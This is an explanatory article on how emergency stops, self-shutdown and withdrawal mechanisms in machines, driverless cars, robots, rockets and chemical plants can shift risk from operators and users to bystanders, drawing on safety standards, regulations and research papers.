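# Shutdown and withdrawal mechanisms for autonomous systems and their effects on bystanders

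## Stopping, safe states and the people affected

A circular saw is harmless once its blade stops, but a car stopped in a motorway lane can still cause harm because traffic is approaching from behind at speed.

Shutdown and withdrawal mechanisms are the controls, software and procedures that let people stop a machine, let a machine stop itself, or let people get clear of a machine that keeps running. Engineers build them into power tools, driverless cars, drones, power stations and software agents. A workshop machine mostly hurts people by moving, so stopping it makes it nearly safe. Stopping a machine is less likely to make it safe if it works among the public or if other people depend on it, because the stop can protect its operators or passengers but leave someone else worse off. Lowering the risk to one group by raising it for another is called a *risk transfer*.

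Switching off a saw doesn't make it safe immediately, because the blade keeps turning. HSENI's *Woodworking safety information sheet* (2018), from Northern Ireland's workplace regulator, gives a stopping time of up to two minutes. HSE's *Braking*, guidance from the regulator for Great Britain, links many serious hand injuries to workers touching tools that were still running down. According to BWF's *What are the Braking requirements under PUWER?*, a trade federation's guide to the 1998 work-equipment rules, a machine needs a brake if someone could touch the tool during the rundown and the normal stopping time exceeds ten seconds, though some band saws may take 35. The underlying rule, quoted in HSE's *Retrofitting woodworking machine brakes* (2014), is that controls must bring equipment "to a safe condition in a safe manner", so both the stopping process and the final state must be safe.

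### Operators, users and bystanders

The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs a system and can normally command it. A *user* is someone who has chosen to use the system, such as a passenger in a robotaxi (a driverless taxi). A *bystander*, or third party, is exposed to the system but neither runs it nor chose to use it. A person's role depends on the system, so a motorist driving behind a robotaxi is the operator of their own car and a bystander to the robotaxi.

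The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006) defines an operator as anyone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves a machine, and an "exposed person" as anyone wholly or partly inside a danger zone in or around it. A machinist at the bench and a visitor walking past are both exposed persons if they are inside the zone, whether or not they agreed to be there. The definition leaves out people farther away, such as a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind a stalled car and who may be several streets from any danger zone.

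Bystanders differ from the other two groups in consent and control. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, a position paper on when machines should refuse orders, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) observe that workers near an industrial robot cannot consent to a risk, or override it, as the robot's operator can. They therefore derive the rule that a user may overrule a refusal meant to protect the user, but not one meant to protect the surroundings. They also warn that an operator might use an override for self-protection while endangering other people.

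The rule is hard to apply. Slavkovik and colleagues let users overrule a refusal that rests only on the law, and one of their examples is a passenger who forces a robotaxi into an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital. That turn can also endanger other people, depending on the traffic, which a passenger in a hurry is likely to judge poorly.

Counting casualties does not settle who may be put at risk. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) imagine a technology that halves all road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths, and they expect some of those affected to object even though total harm has fallen. They would therefore have developers satisfy a set of constraints, including one on who must find the system's safety acceptable, instead of minimising total harm. A numerical limit on the risk to any individual is one such constraint. They concede that some constraints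 may reduce a system's net benefit, and possibly even its net safety.

### Override, self-shutdown and withdrawal

An *override* lets a person impose a command on the system whatever it is doing. The European Union's Machinery Regulation gives a narrow version of this power to the supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery, meaning machines that travel and work without an operator constantly in control. The supervisor may remotely stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state, but only while able to see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly. If the supervisory function is inactive, the machine must not be able to operate. How well an override protects bystanders depends on the judgement and goodwill of the person using it.

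*Self-shutdown* works without anyone watching. The same regulation requires remote-controlled machinery to stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, a stop signal arrives, a fault appears in a safety-related part, or an expected validation signal fails to arrive in time. The designers decide in advance what counts as a problem. They usually also decide that stopping is better than continuing, which is usually true on a factory floor.

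*Withdrawal* takes the person out of danger while the system keeps running. An ejection seat can save a pilot, but the aircraft flies on with nobody at the controls, and the seat by itself does not protect anyone below. A fence instead keeps bystanders away from a running machine, though public roads have no such fence. The European Union requires autonomous mobile machinery to work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, to carry devices that detect nearby people, animals and obstacles, or to do both if the risk assessment requires it.

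A remotely driven car can combine all three. The driver sits at a desk, out of danger, and can brake the car by radio, and the car has to stop itself if the link fails. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out that companies may call in a remote driver for situations the automated system cannot handle, such as a construction site. If the connection drops there, the driver has no control and the automated system is outside the conditions its makers designed it for, with construction workers and other motorists around it. They propose allowing remote driving only where the car can reach an adequate stop without the link. Remote drivers could then no longer take over in every situation the automated system cannot handle.

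### Safe states and the ways a system can fail

A *safe state* is one in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. Brettin and colleagues take this definition, and most of their terms for failure, from *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021). Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues wrote that paper because engineers were using the same words for different things. Some of these differences matter for bystanders. Stolte and colleagues cite an earlier definition by Thorn and colleagues, in which a safe state is a condition where the vehicle and its occupants are safe. A car parked across the exit of a fire station could meet that definition. Another definition, by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, treats the safe state as a property of the controlled object rather than the computer controlling it, so for the saw it applies to the blade rather than the switch.

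Under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, a risk is unreasonable if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in the context. Koopman and Widen trace a blind spot to the standard's definition of a hazard as something caused by malfunctioning behaviour. A car that stops as its designers intended has not malfunctioned, even if it is holding up an ambulance.

Stolte and colleagues classify systems by how they behave under a particular combination of faults, *f*. They assign a value *o(f)* of 1 if the system stays in a safe state and still provides its function, 0 if it stays safe but no longer provides its function, and −1 otherwise. For a system that still works, they then compare its available performance, *pₐ*, with the nominal performance expected of a fault-free system, *pₙ*.

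| Term | After the fault | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Works as well as before, in a safe state | *o(f)* = 1 and *pₐ* ≥ *pₙ* |
| Fail-degraded | Works less well, in a safe state | *o(f)* = 1 and *pₐ* < *pₙ* |
| Fail-safe | Ceases its function and moves to a defined condition that keeps it in a safe state | *o(f)* = 0 |
| Fail-unsafe | Cannot maintain a safe state | *o(f)* = −1 |

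A car engine's limp-home mode is fail-degraded because it lets the driver continue at reduced speed. Designers aim for fail-operational behaviour where suddenly losing a function would itself be dangerous, as with the steering of a moving car. Some engineers call a system fail-operational if it keeps just enough of its function to reach a safe state, but Stolte and colleagues reserve the term for systems that keep full performance.

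In their worked example, an electronic steering system has two motors, A and B, that push the same steering rack. When motor A develops a fault, it drops to zero torque and, considered alone, has failed safe. Whether the car remains safe depends on motor B. If B can supply the whole range of torque that steering requires, the steering is fail-operational. If B can supply only part of that range, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If B can't supply enough to drive safely, the car is unsafe even though motor A failed safe.

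The labels therefore apply to a system only for a given set of faults. Car engineers regularly assume one fault at a time, and a machine that is fail-safe under that assumption may be fail-unsafe when two faults occur together.

### How surroundings and time change a safe state

The analysis that moved from motor A to the steering can also be extended beyond the car. Stolte and colleagues note that nobody can judge a safe state without looking at neighbouring systems, which include other road users. When a faulty car pulls over, the drivers around it may have to adapt. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) point out that driverless cars handle uncertainty on the assumption that stopping reduces risk because the surroundings can adjust to a stationary vehicle. They still think it is best for a car with a mechanical failure or degraded sensors to stop. But they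 argue that the assumption fails where police officers or firefighters are directing events and need the road clear within seconds. Their evidence is a collection of publicly reported incidents, which shows that such conflicts happen but not how often.

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, compare places where a driverless car might stop. Stopping in a motorway lane is usually not considered safe, because of the difference in speed between the stopped car and the traffic. Stopping on a city street is less critical, since speeds are lower and drivers are more used to stationary cars. The hard shoulder of a motorway usually carries the least risk, though even that may be more than is acceptable. Kröger and Brettin rank these places by reasoned judgement and give no measured values. Their ranking explains why engineers distinguish a safe state from the *minimal risk condition*,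 the stable halt a driverless car aims for when it cannot finish a trip. That halt may be only the least bad option available.

The risk of a stop can also depend on how long it lasts. The saw stays harmless for as long as it is at rest, but Kröger and Brettin conclude that a car on the hard shoulder may not stay safe because the traffic around it changes. They want such a stop ended as quickly as possible. They cite earlier work by Gyllenhammar and colleagues, who would judge these stops by how often they occur, how risky the position is and how fast someone resolves them. These three factors trade off against each other. For example, if the danger per minute stays constant, stopping in a place twice as dangerous for a tenth of the time exposes people to a fifth of the risk.

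### The five parts of a stop

Any stop consists of a trigger, an authority, a stopping action, a resting state and a restart. Each of these can shift harm from one group of people to another.

The *trigger* is the event that makes the machine stop. A trigger that is too sensitive causes needless stops that other people have to cope with, while one that is not sensitive enough leaves them in the machine's path. Kröger and Brettin list nearly thirty reasons for a driverless car to stop, including a failed power supply, flash ice and the behaviour of its occupants. Some are outside the maker's control. Brettin and colleagues note, for example, that a remote-driving company cannot directly influence the mobile-phone masts its cars depend on.

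*Authority* determines who or what may trigger a stop and who may cancel it. If only the operator and the user have authority, they can stop the system or keep it running to suit themselves, and a bystander can do little except move away.

During the *stopping action*, the danger can shift to whoever is closest. Some designers of remote driving have proposed keeping a clear corridor ahead of the car so that it can brake without hitting anything if the link fails. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) examines the space behind the car, where a driver following closely cannot foresee the braking and may run into it. Brettin and colleagues report a simulation of this case, by several of the same team, for an urban road and a range of braking rates and reaction times. Under the simulation's assumptions, braking in a straight line was unsafe, with a high probability of a rear-end collision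 even when the car braked no harder than a human driver would. Gentler braking gives the following driver more time to react, but the car also travels further towards whatever is ahead.

The *resting state* shifts harm to people who need the space the machine occupies or the service it has stopped providing. Emergency crews may have to move a halted car before they can start their own work. A stopped machine can also do damage without blocking anyone. A pesticide sprayer can still leak, for example, so the European Union requires manufacturers to prevent losses while the spraying function is stopped.

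Restarting a halted machine puts people at risk if they have adjusted to it standing still. Kröger and Brettin warn that a halted car that moves off again may confuse drivers who were steering around it. They add that the car may stop somewhere worse if the remote operator loses the connection partway or the fault makes it swerve. European rules let a fully automated vehicle move again only after a self-check or an operator has confirmed that the cause of the halt is gone. In the regulations and standards they reviewed, Kröger and Brettin found no detailed specifications for what should happen next, and nothing on removing a car whose fault persists. In the hardest cases they describe, both leaving the car in place and moving it pose an unacceptable risk.

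## How safety rules weigh risk to operators against risk to the public

When it is dangerous either to leave a halted car in place or to move it, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. Regulators of nuclear power and rocket launches set numerical limits on risk before driverless cars reached public roads, and they made the limits stricter for the public than for people who work near the hazard.

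The usual case for separate limits for workers and the public rests on consent, control and exposure. Workers know something about the dangers of the job, are trained and paid to do it, and can complain or resign. People who live beside the site earn nothing for the risk and may not know about it. Some of them are children or ill, and some are at home all day, whereas a worker leaves at the end of a shift. The case is weaker when workers badly need the wage, because they have less choice about accepting the risk, and when neighbours benefit from the site, as they do when they use a power station's electricity.

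### Britain's three regions of risk

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. People put up with a tolerable risk for the sake of some benefit, but whoever creates it must still make it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A broadly acceptable risk is low enough that regulators seldom ask for further measures. HSE had already defined three regions of risk in a 1992 document on nuclear power stations, according to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where a major chemical accident could happen.

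HSE calls the reasoning behind a fixed upper limit equity-based. It starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. If a person's risk is above the limit and no further precaution can lower it, the risk is unacceptable "whatever the benefits", even if the company responsible provides jobs or electricity.

UK radiation law allows workers a much higher dose than the public. The yearly limits that took effect in 2000 were 20 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) for an adult employee and 1 for a member of the public, according to Hansard (2002), the record of the UK Parliament. The earlier limits were 50 and 5, so both fell, but the ratio doubled from 10 to 20.

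The limit for workers is based on a risk of death of 1 in 1,000 a year. According to radiation-safety material from the University of Glasgow, someone who received 20 millisieverts every year of a working life would not exceed that risk until retirement age, and would face an average risk of 1 in 1,300 a year. Few workers should come near the maximum, because employers must also keep doses as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). If risk rises in proportion to dose, as radiation protection generally assumes, a working-age adult who received the public's maximum every year would face about a twentieth of the worker's risk, or roughly 1 in 26,000 a year.

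Regulators sometimes impose stricter controls than the level of risk alone would justify. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for commercial providers of certain adventure activities. HSE acknowledges that the historical risk of death was low and that it normally reserves licensing for hazards such as explosives, nuclear installations and asbestos. It explains the exception by pointing to the public's expectation of a very high standard of care from organisations that take charge of young people.

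### American limits for rocket launches

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches in the United States, and since March 2026 it has done so entirely under a set of rules called Part 450 (FAA, 2026). The risk limits are in *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations. They apply to each launch separately, and the limits for re-entry from orbit are the same.

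| Group | Greatest chance that any one person is a casualty | Greatest expected number of casualties in the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| The public | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 |
| Neighbouring operations personnel | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 |

Neighbouring operations personnel are people at the launch site or an adjacent one who are not involved in the launch, such as another company's crew on the next pad. The FAA classed them as members of the public when it proposed the category in the Federal Register's *Streamlined Launch and Reentry Licensing Requirements* (2019). These limits cover only risk to the public, so they don't apply to the launch company's own crew. To protect people in aircraft, the operator must separately set up hazard areas that keep the chance of dangerous debris hitting an aircraft to 1 in a million or less.

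The rules allow a neighbouring worker ten times the individual risk they allow an ordinary member of the public, but they allow neighbouring workers as a group only twice the public's total. If everyone exposed were at the individual maximum, 20 workers would reach their group limit, compared with 100 members of the public. The individual limit therefore matters most when a launch endangers only a few people, and the collective limit becomes the tighter constraint as the number grows.

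Both limits apply to each launch separately. Someone exposed to the maximum risk by 100 launches a year would face an annual risk of about 1 in 10,000. The national total also grows with the number of flights. ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing* (2026) reports an official forecast of 10,000 licensed launches and re-entries a year by 2035. If each posed the maximum permitted risk to the public, there would be an average of one casualty a year.

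The FAA has considered addressing this with an annual risk "budget" for the whole industry. It put the idea to SpARC, an industry committee that advises it on Part 450, but the members could not agree unanimously on any approach. They asked the FAA to consider raising the existing limits, which follow figures that government launch ranges adopted more than 15 years ago. The committee complains that the FAA began counting the risk to ships outside the launch and landing areas toward the limit without raising it. It also argues that strict limits on flying over land push launches over the same stretches of ocean, which raises the risk there. That would transfer risk from people on land to people at sea, but the committee does not measure this effect, and the companies it speaks for would gain from looser limits.

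The FAA proposed eight changes to its launch licensing rules in October and November 2026, none of which would alter the four limits in the table. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) reports that a final rule that took effect on 9 November corrects six errors and inconsistencies, and that the FAA says it changes no obligations. One of the October proposals would change who is counted in the calculation by letting operators who analyse distant blast effects consider only existing places where people could be at risk, not hypothetical ones. A wider overhaul is due in 2027, according to *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley.

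### Calculating expected casualties

*Expected casualties* are the average number of people hurt per operation, calculated over all possible failures. In its simplest form the calculation is:

*E* = sum over all failures of (*p* × *A* × *D*)

Here *p* is the probability of a particular failure, *A* is its casualty area, the area where the debris would hurt anyone present, and *D* is the number of people per square kilometre where the debris lands. A full launch analysis also has to cover explosions and toxic releases.

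Suppose a vehicle has a 2% chance of breaking up over farmland with 50 people per square kilometre, and its debris has a casualty area of 0.001 square kilometres. The expected number of casualties is 0.02 × 0.001 × 50 = 0.001, which is ten times the public limit of 0.0001. The operator could meet the limit by cutting the chance of a break-up to 0.2%, or by flying over land with five people per square kilometre.

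A rare failure can add more risk than a common one. Suppose the same vehicle also has a 0.1% chance of breaking up over a town with 2,000 people per square kilometre. That adds 0.001 × 0.001 × 2,000 = 0.002, twice the contribution of the farmland failure, even though a breakup over the town is one-twentieth as likely.

An average can hide how bad a single accident would be, so the FAA has a second test. *Conditional expected casualties* are the average number of people hurt if a given failure happens, so the calculation leaves out *p*. The figure is 0.05 for the farmland and 2 for the town, and the limit is 0.001. An operator over that limit must either be able to abort the flight or show that the vehicle is reliable enough. SpARC points out that FAA guidance sets the reliability standard at no failures in 87,000 flights, at a time when the agency had licensed just over 900 launches and 54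 re-entries in its history.

SpARC objects that even a very reliable re-entry vehicle fails the conditional test because it passes over people. This burdens operators whose vehicles have to fly over land to reach their landing site. But the test exists to protect people from an unlikely catastrophe, and a more reliable vehicle could still cause as much harm if it failed. One of the November proposals would relax the requirement for vehicles that drift down from orbit without control. According to Jspace News, their operators could instead show that the vehicle would break up enough to rule out a single event expected to cause multiple casualties.

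### Counting only users or counting everyone

None of these calculations protects people whom the analyst leaves out. HSE gives the example of factory extractor fans, which clear a hazardous substance from the air that workers breathe but may raise the risk to the community outside. An assessment of the workforce alone would record an improvement. HSE says it compares the reduction in one risk with any increase in others.

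The same omission can reverse a decision about stopping a machine. The figures below are invented and give the number of people hurt per million such decisions.

| Choice | Users hurt | Others hurt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Stop | 1 | 6 | 7 |

Designers who use the same data correctly can reach opposite decisions, depending on whose injuries they count. If stopping a machine would cut injuries to users from four to one but injure five more bystanders, a designer who counts only users will make it stop, and one who counts everyone will keep it running. The FAA considers the whole public when it tells operators to avoid aborting a flight if doing so would put the public at greater collective risk than continuing. Armies face a similar choice when protecting their own soldiers shifts danger to civilians.

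Giving bystanders some weight may not change the outcome. If one injured bystander counts as *w* injured users, continuing scores 4 + *w* and stopping scores 1 + 6*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 0.6, so a designer who gives bystanders half the weight of users will still make the machine stop.

A company can also leave injured people out of its safety record by blaming someone else for the crash. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a case based on a real robotaxi crash. The robotaxi turns across the path of a speeding car, expecting the car to turn off, and then makes an emergency stop in the car's lane. Several people are hurt in the collision. The company argues that their injuries should not count against its safety record because the other driver was more at fault. Koopman and Widen would count every crash, regardless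 of who was to blame. They would also have engineers consider any harm that could follow a stop in a traffic lane when assessing that stop.

### Minimising total harm

When a rule counts the risk to both operators and the public, the most direct policy is to choose whatever hurts the fewest people. This appeals to anyone who might be a passenger one day and a pedestrian the next, because it gives them the best odds before they know which they will be. Cost-benefit analysis can follow the same logic by giving every prevented death the same value. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) used about £1 million in 2001, although it considered higher values appropriate for risks to which people are strongly averse.

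The total number of deaths doesn't show who gains and who loses. In an example that Koopman and Widen take from the researcher Noah Goodall, an automated vehicle kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, and may be unacceptable despite the net saving of 900 lives. They add a case of their own in which total deaths fall by half but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also point out that courts don't average a driver's conduct over time, so someone who has driven blamelessly for 40 years is still guilty of running a red light while drunk.

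They also question whether anyone can measure the average. When they wrote, robotaxi companies were each claiming one to three million miles of driving, while Americans had about one road death per 74 million miles. They estimated that a meaningful comparison of deaths might need a hundred times more driving. The comparison also needs a fair human baseline, but in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous types of road as on the safest. A faulty software update can also affect hundreds of cars at once, so a good record may be little help in predicting next month's safety.

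A system can be safer on average even if one part of it makes it more dangerous. Koopman and Widen imagine cars that are 10% safer than the existing fleet only because they all have automatic emergency braking. The same cars would be safer still if people drove them instead of the computer. Koopman and Widen call this a *risk subsidy*. They also cite Goodall's estimate that, after adjustment, early adopters of one automation feature crashed 11% more often with it on than off.

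Someone who wants to minimise total harm can accept the points about measurement and ask for better data. The alternatives need even more data, because deaths among pedestrians or road workers are rarer than deaths overall and so take longer to compare. The objection about who gains and who loses is harder to answer. The best reply is that rejecting the vehicle in Goodall's example would mean 900 more deaths, which matter just as much even though nobody can name the victims in advance. Koopman and Widen regard a reduction in net harm as necessary but insufficient, and US regulators already look beyond it. The national road-safety agency orders recalls over specific defects or patterns of crashes and has not historically weighed a vehicle's overall balance of risk, as Koopman and Widen note in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*.

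### Capping each person's risk

A limit on individual risk prevents the worst concentrations of harm. The operator has to protect the person living nearest the launch pad even if everyone else would prefer to move the danger elsewhere or accept it. Such a limit is also easier to apply than a promise to minimise harm, because an inspector only has to compare an estimate of the risk with the limit.

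A cap on individual risk doesn't account for how many people are exposed. If a million people each face a one-in-a-million chance of injury, all of them are within the FAA's individual limit, yet on average one will be hurt. An operator could also shift risk from its users to bystanders without breaking the rule, as long as no bystander exceeded the limit. A cap can also forbid an action that would save many lives if the action would put one person slightly over the limit.

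Regulators address the first two problems by adding other rules. The FAA's collective limit restricts the number of people an operator can expose to risk, and Britain's ALARP duty requires companies to keep reducing risks that are already under the cap. Neither rule helps in the last case, where defenders of caps have to accept that some lives will go unsaved. Their justification is that a right to protection means little if it disappears whenever enough other people would benefit.

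### Protecting people who are not involved

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, which reported to the transport ministry in 2017, combined a test of total harm with special protection for bystanders. Koopman and Widen describe three of its rules. Under rule 2, the state should license automated driving only if it promises to cause less harm than human driving, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. Rule 3 allows risks that technology cannot remove, as long as that balance holds. For crashes the car can no longer avoid, rule 9 prohibits weighing one life against another or transferring harm to people who gain nothing directly from the automation. For example, a car may not run over a pedestrian on the pavement to save its passengers.

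Koopman and Widen turn this into a design rule. The car tries to avoid hurting anyone, but once it is likely to hurt someone, it may not do anything that would harm a person who was not already in danger. It may brake or steer into an empty space, but it may not swerve away from a tree and into a pedestrian, even if several passengers would probably be spared severe injury.

One objection to a strict ban on transferring harm to outsiders is that more people may die. Suppose that in the earlier table continuing hurt nine users instead of four. Continuing would then hurt ten people in total and stopping would hurt seven, but stopping would raise the number of injured bystanders from one to six. The ban would therefore keep the machine running, and three more people would be hurt per million occasions. The ban is also hard to apply consistently, since every car journey puts some pedestrian at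 a small risk.

The commission's rules avoid the second difficulty by leaving everyday risk to rules 2 and 3 and restricting the ban to unavoidable crashes. Even for those crashes, as Koopman and Widen acknowledge, the commission accepted that reducing the total number of innocent people hurt may sometimes be justifiable. To the objection that the ban could lead to more deaths, they reply that people don't agree on the best outcome of such a crash, so a simple rule is defensible until they do. They add that these crashes should be a small fraction of all crashes, and that a car that often faces them has more serious faults.

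That last reply does not apply well to shutdowns. A machine may stop many times for every unavoidable crash, and its designers choose the stopping rule in advance for the whole fleet, so even a small transfer of risk adds up. A recommendation from the European Commission's 2020 report on the ethics of automated vehicles fits better. As Koopman and Widen summarise it, no category of road user should face an increased risk of harm, even if the total risk falls. But if analysts divide the public into narrow enough categories, some group will nearly always be worse off. One way to limit this problem is to focus on groups that are already vulnerable, as Britain's Law Commission did in 2022 when it recommended avoiding transfers of risk to them.

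## Emergency stops and what happens when power is cut

Stopping a factory machine usually makes it safer for everyone nearby, so the standards deal mainly with how it stops and how it is kept stopped. A safe stop is harder to design for machines that need power to hold up a load, cool a chemical or stay upright, because that power can be what protects people nearby.

### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories.

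| Category | What happens to the power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The controls cut power to the motors at once | A small conveyor that halts almost immediately without power |
| 1 | The motors use power to slow the machine, and the controls cut it once the machine is at rest | A fast robot arm |
| 2 | The motors slow the machine, then keep their power and hold it in position | A robot that pauses while a worker loads a part |

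An emergency stop may use category 0 or 1, depending on the designer's risk assessment. It cannot use category 2, because a motor that still has power can move again if the controls fail. Category 0 relies on the fewest parts, but it isn't always the quickest. A motor that brakes a saw blade electrically may stop it in seconds, far sooner than the blade would stop by coasting. A category 1 stop depends on the controls working while the machine slows, so designers often add a timer that cuts the power even if the machine is still moving.

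The same standard separately covers emergency *switching off*, which disconnects the supply to protect people from electric shock. This causes a category 0 stop of the motors. If an abrupt stop would be dangerous, the designer may instead have to keep people away from live parts, so that emergency switching off isn't needed.

ISO 13850 requires that a single human action start an emergency stop. The stop must work at all times, in every operating mode, and override the machine's other functions. Once pressed, the button stays in until someone resets it by hand at the same place. The reset may permit a restart but not cause one. Designers may not rely on a button in place of guards, because it does nothing until somebody notices the danger and reaches it. The stop also must not disable other protective functions, such as a means of freeing someone who is trapped.

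An escalator's stop button takes effect immediately, so pressing it without cause can injure riders, as Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people interrupt machines and software.

### A robot arm from button press to rest

Suppose a worker sees a colleague inside the fence around a robot arm and presses the emergency stop. The button opens two sets of contacts that normally carry current, so a broken wire has the same effect as a press. In a category 1 stop, the safety controls then use the motors to slow all the joints together, which keeps the arm close to its programmed path. Once the arm is at rest, the controls cut the power and springs clamp the brakes onto the joints. Electricity holds these brakes open during normal operation, so they also close in a power cut.

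The arm keeps moving in the meantime. If its tip is travelling at 2 metres per second and the controls take 0.1 seconds to respond, it covers 0.2 metres before it begins to slow. If the motors then slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it travels another 0.4 metres before stopping (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). It would hit a person half a metre away at 1 metre per second. These figures are invented, but real stopping distances also grow with speed, and usually with the arm's load and reach. Fences and light curtains therefore have to stand far enough back for the arm to stop before anyone reaches it.

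A category 0 stop cuts the power while the arm is at full speed. Each joint then slows at its own rate, so the arm may swing off its path and hit something it would otherwise have missed. A raised arm may also drop, because its motors immediately stop holding it up but the brakes take a moment to close. An object in free fall drops about 5 centimetres in the first tenth of a second. Friction in the gears reduces the arm's actual drop, while a worn brake increases it.

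The load needs separate protection because a suction cup or an electromagnet can let go when its supply fails. A part that was moving sideways may then fly out of the cell towards people who were not near the arm. The European Union's 2006 machinery directive requires that a power failure not make a machine drop or eject a piece it is holding. Designers can meet this requirement with a gripper held shut by springs, or with a valve that traps the vacuum in a suction cup.

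If a robot arm has pinned someone against a table when power is cut, the brakes that protect other people by holding the arm still also keep it pressed against the trapped person. Rescuers need a way to move the joints without motor power, usually by releasing the brakes. But a released joint can sink under its own weight and crush the person further, so rescuers may have to support the arm with a hoist first. Backing the arm away under power is sometimes quicker, but the emergency stop has removed that option. A safe layout leaves enough room between the arm and fixed objects that the arm can't trap anyone.

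### Humanoid robots

A robot arm has a fixed base and brakes to hold it up, but a humanoid robot has to keep balancing. If it loses power while walking, it falls, possibly onto someone. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argues that, rather than cut power, its emergency stop should hand control to a separate program, the fallback controller, which brings the robot to a stable standing posture. The paper calls this posture the minimum risk condition, a term borrowed from driverless cars.

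Whether the stop works depends on what the robot is doing when it begins. For each state *x*, meaning the robot's position and motion at one instant, Sun and colleagues define

*V*(*x*) is the probability that the robot reaches the standing posture within a time limit without falling, making a forbidden collision or overextending a joint.

A state counts as stoppable if *V*(*x*) is at least a chosen threshold, *α*. If *α* is 0.95, for example, the stop must succeed at least 95 times in 100. The set of stoppable states depends on the fallback controller, so a better controller would enlarge it.

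Nobody can calculate *V* exactly for a machine with 29 joints, and finding it by trial and error would wreck the robot, so Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it. They recorded a Unitree G1 humanoid taking an object from a conveyor cart, walking to another area and putting the object down. They then loaded recorded moments into a simulator, triggered the stop and labelled each moment by whether the simulated robot came to rest safely. Most moments during ordinary work are easy to stop from and add little to the network's training. Their method, PRISM, therefore finds where the trained network makes its largest errors, takes more samples from similar moments in new runs and trains the network again.

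The table compares PRISM with sampling at even intervals, first for simulated runs and then for runs recorded on the real robot.

| Runs and method | States used for training | Stoppable states identified correctly | Unstoppable states identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, PRISM | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Simulated, even sampling, similar number of states | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
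| Simulated, even sampling, same number of runs | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Recorded, PRISM | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| Recorded, even sampling, similar number of states | 4,169 | 82.2% | 88.7% |
| Recorded, even sampling, same number of runs | 6,820 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

PRISM's main benefit is that it needs about 40% fewer training states than even sampling of the same runs to detect dangerous moments about as well. On the recorded runs, it missed about 6% of the unstoppable states and raised a false alarm on 30% of the stoppable ones. Sun and colleagues consider false alarms much less serious than missed dangers, but a robot that stopped at every alarm would interrupt its work often. The test used only five runs. Its labels came from simulated stops, so the result shows how well the network predicts the simulator, not how often a real G1 would stop safely.

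In the simulation, the robot usually failed by hitting something with its arms on their way to the resting posture while its legs stayed still, rather than by falling. This happened because the fallback controller takes no account of the surroundings. The danger was greatest when the robot was picking up or putting down an object. The same movement could hit a person standing at the cart, and there is no particular reason to expect the network to predict this well, because it learned one task in one known environment. When Sun and colleagues raised the floor friction in the simulator, the network's accuracy on unstoppable states fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, since a robot that stops sharply on a grippy floor can tip over its own feet.

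They propose that the network should also trigger the stop by itself whenever the estimated chance of success falls below *α*. This only helps if *α* is high enough to leave a margin, because starting a stop that is likely to fail may cause the accident. For such cases, they suggest that a future controller could first steer the robot back to a state from which it can stop.

The claim that the monitor can meet SIL 2, an industrial reliability grade for safety functions, goes further than the evidence. It is based on simulations in which the monitor, on a cautious setting, identified 99.4% of unstoppable states but misclassified 38% of stoppable ones. For a function that works continuously, SIL 2 requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, and the percentage of states classified correctly doesn't measure that rate. In 2025 an ISO committee began work on ISO 25785-1,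 a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance.

### Process plants

A chemical plant can stay dangerous after every motor has stopped. Perez contrasts an escalator, which one button can stop, with a process plant, which must be shut down in sequence. For example, a reactor in which two chemicals combine and give off heat may have a pump to circulate cooling water and a stirrer to spread the heat. Cutting all the power stops the pump and the stirrer, but the chemicals already in the vessel keep reacting and giving off heat.

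Suppose the vessel holds 10 tonnes of liquid that takes 2 kilojoules per kilogram to warm by 1°C, and the reaction gives off 500 kilowatts of heat. Without cooling, the liquid warms at first by 1.5°C a minute. At that rate a 60°C rise would take 40 minutes, but many reactions roughly double in speed with every 10°C, which would cut the time to less than ten minutes, provided enough of the chemicals remain. The liquid may then boil or break down into gas until a relief valve opens to keep the vessel from bursting. The valve protects the operators beside the vessel, but if it vents straight into the air, the neighbours may breathe in what it releases.

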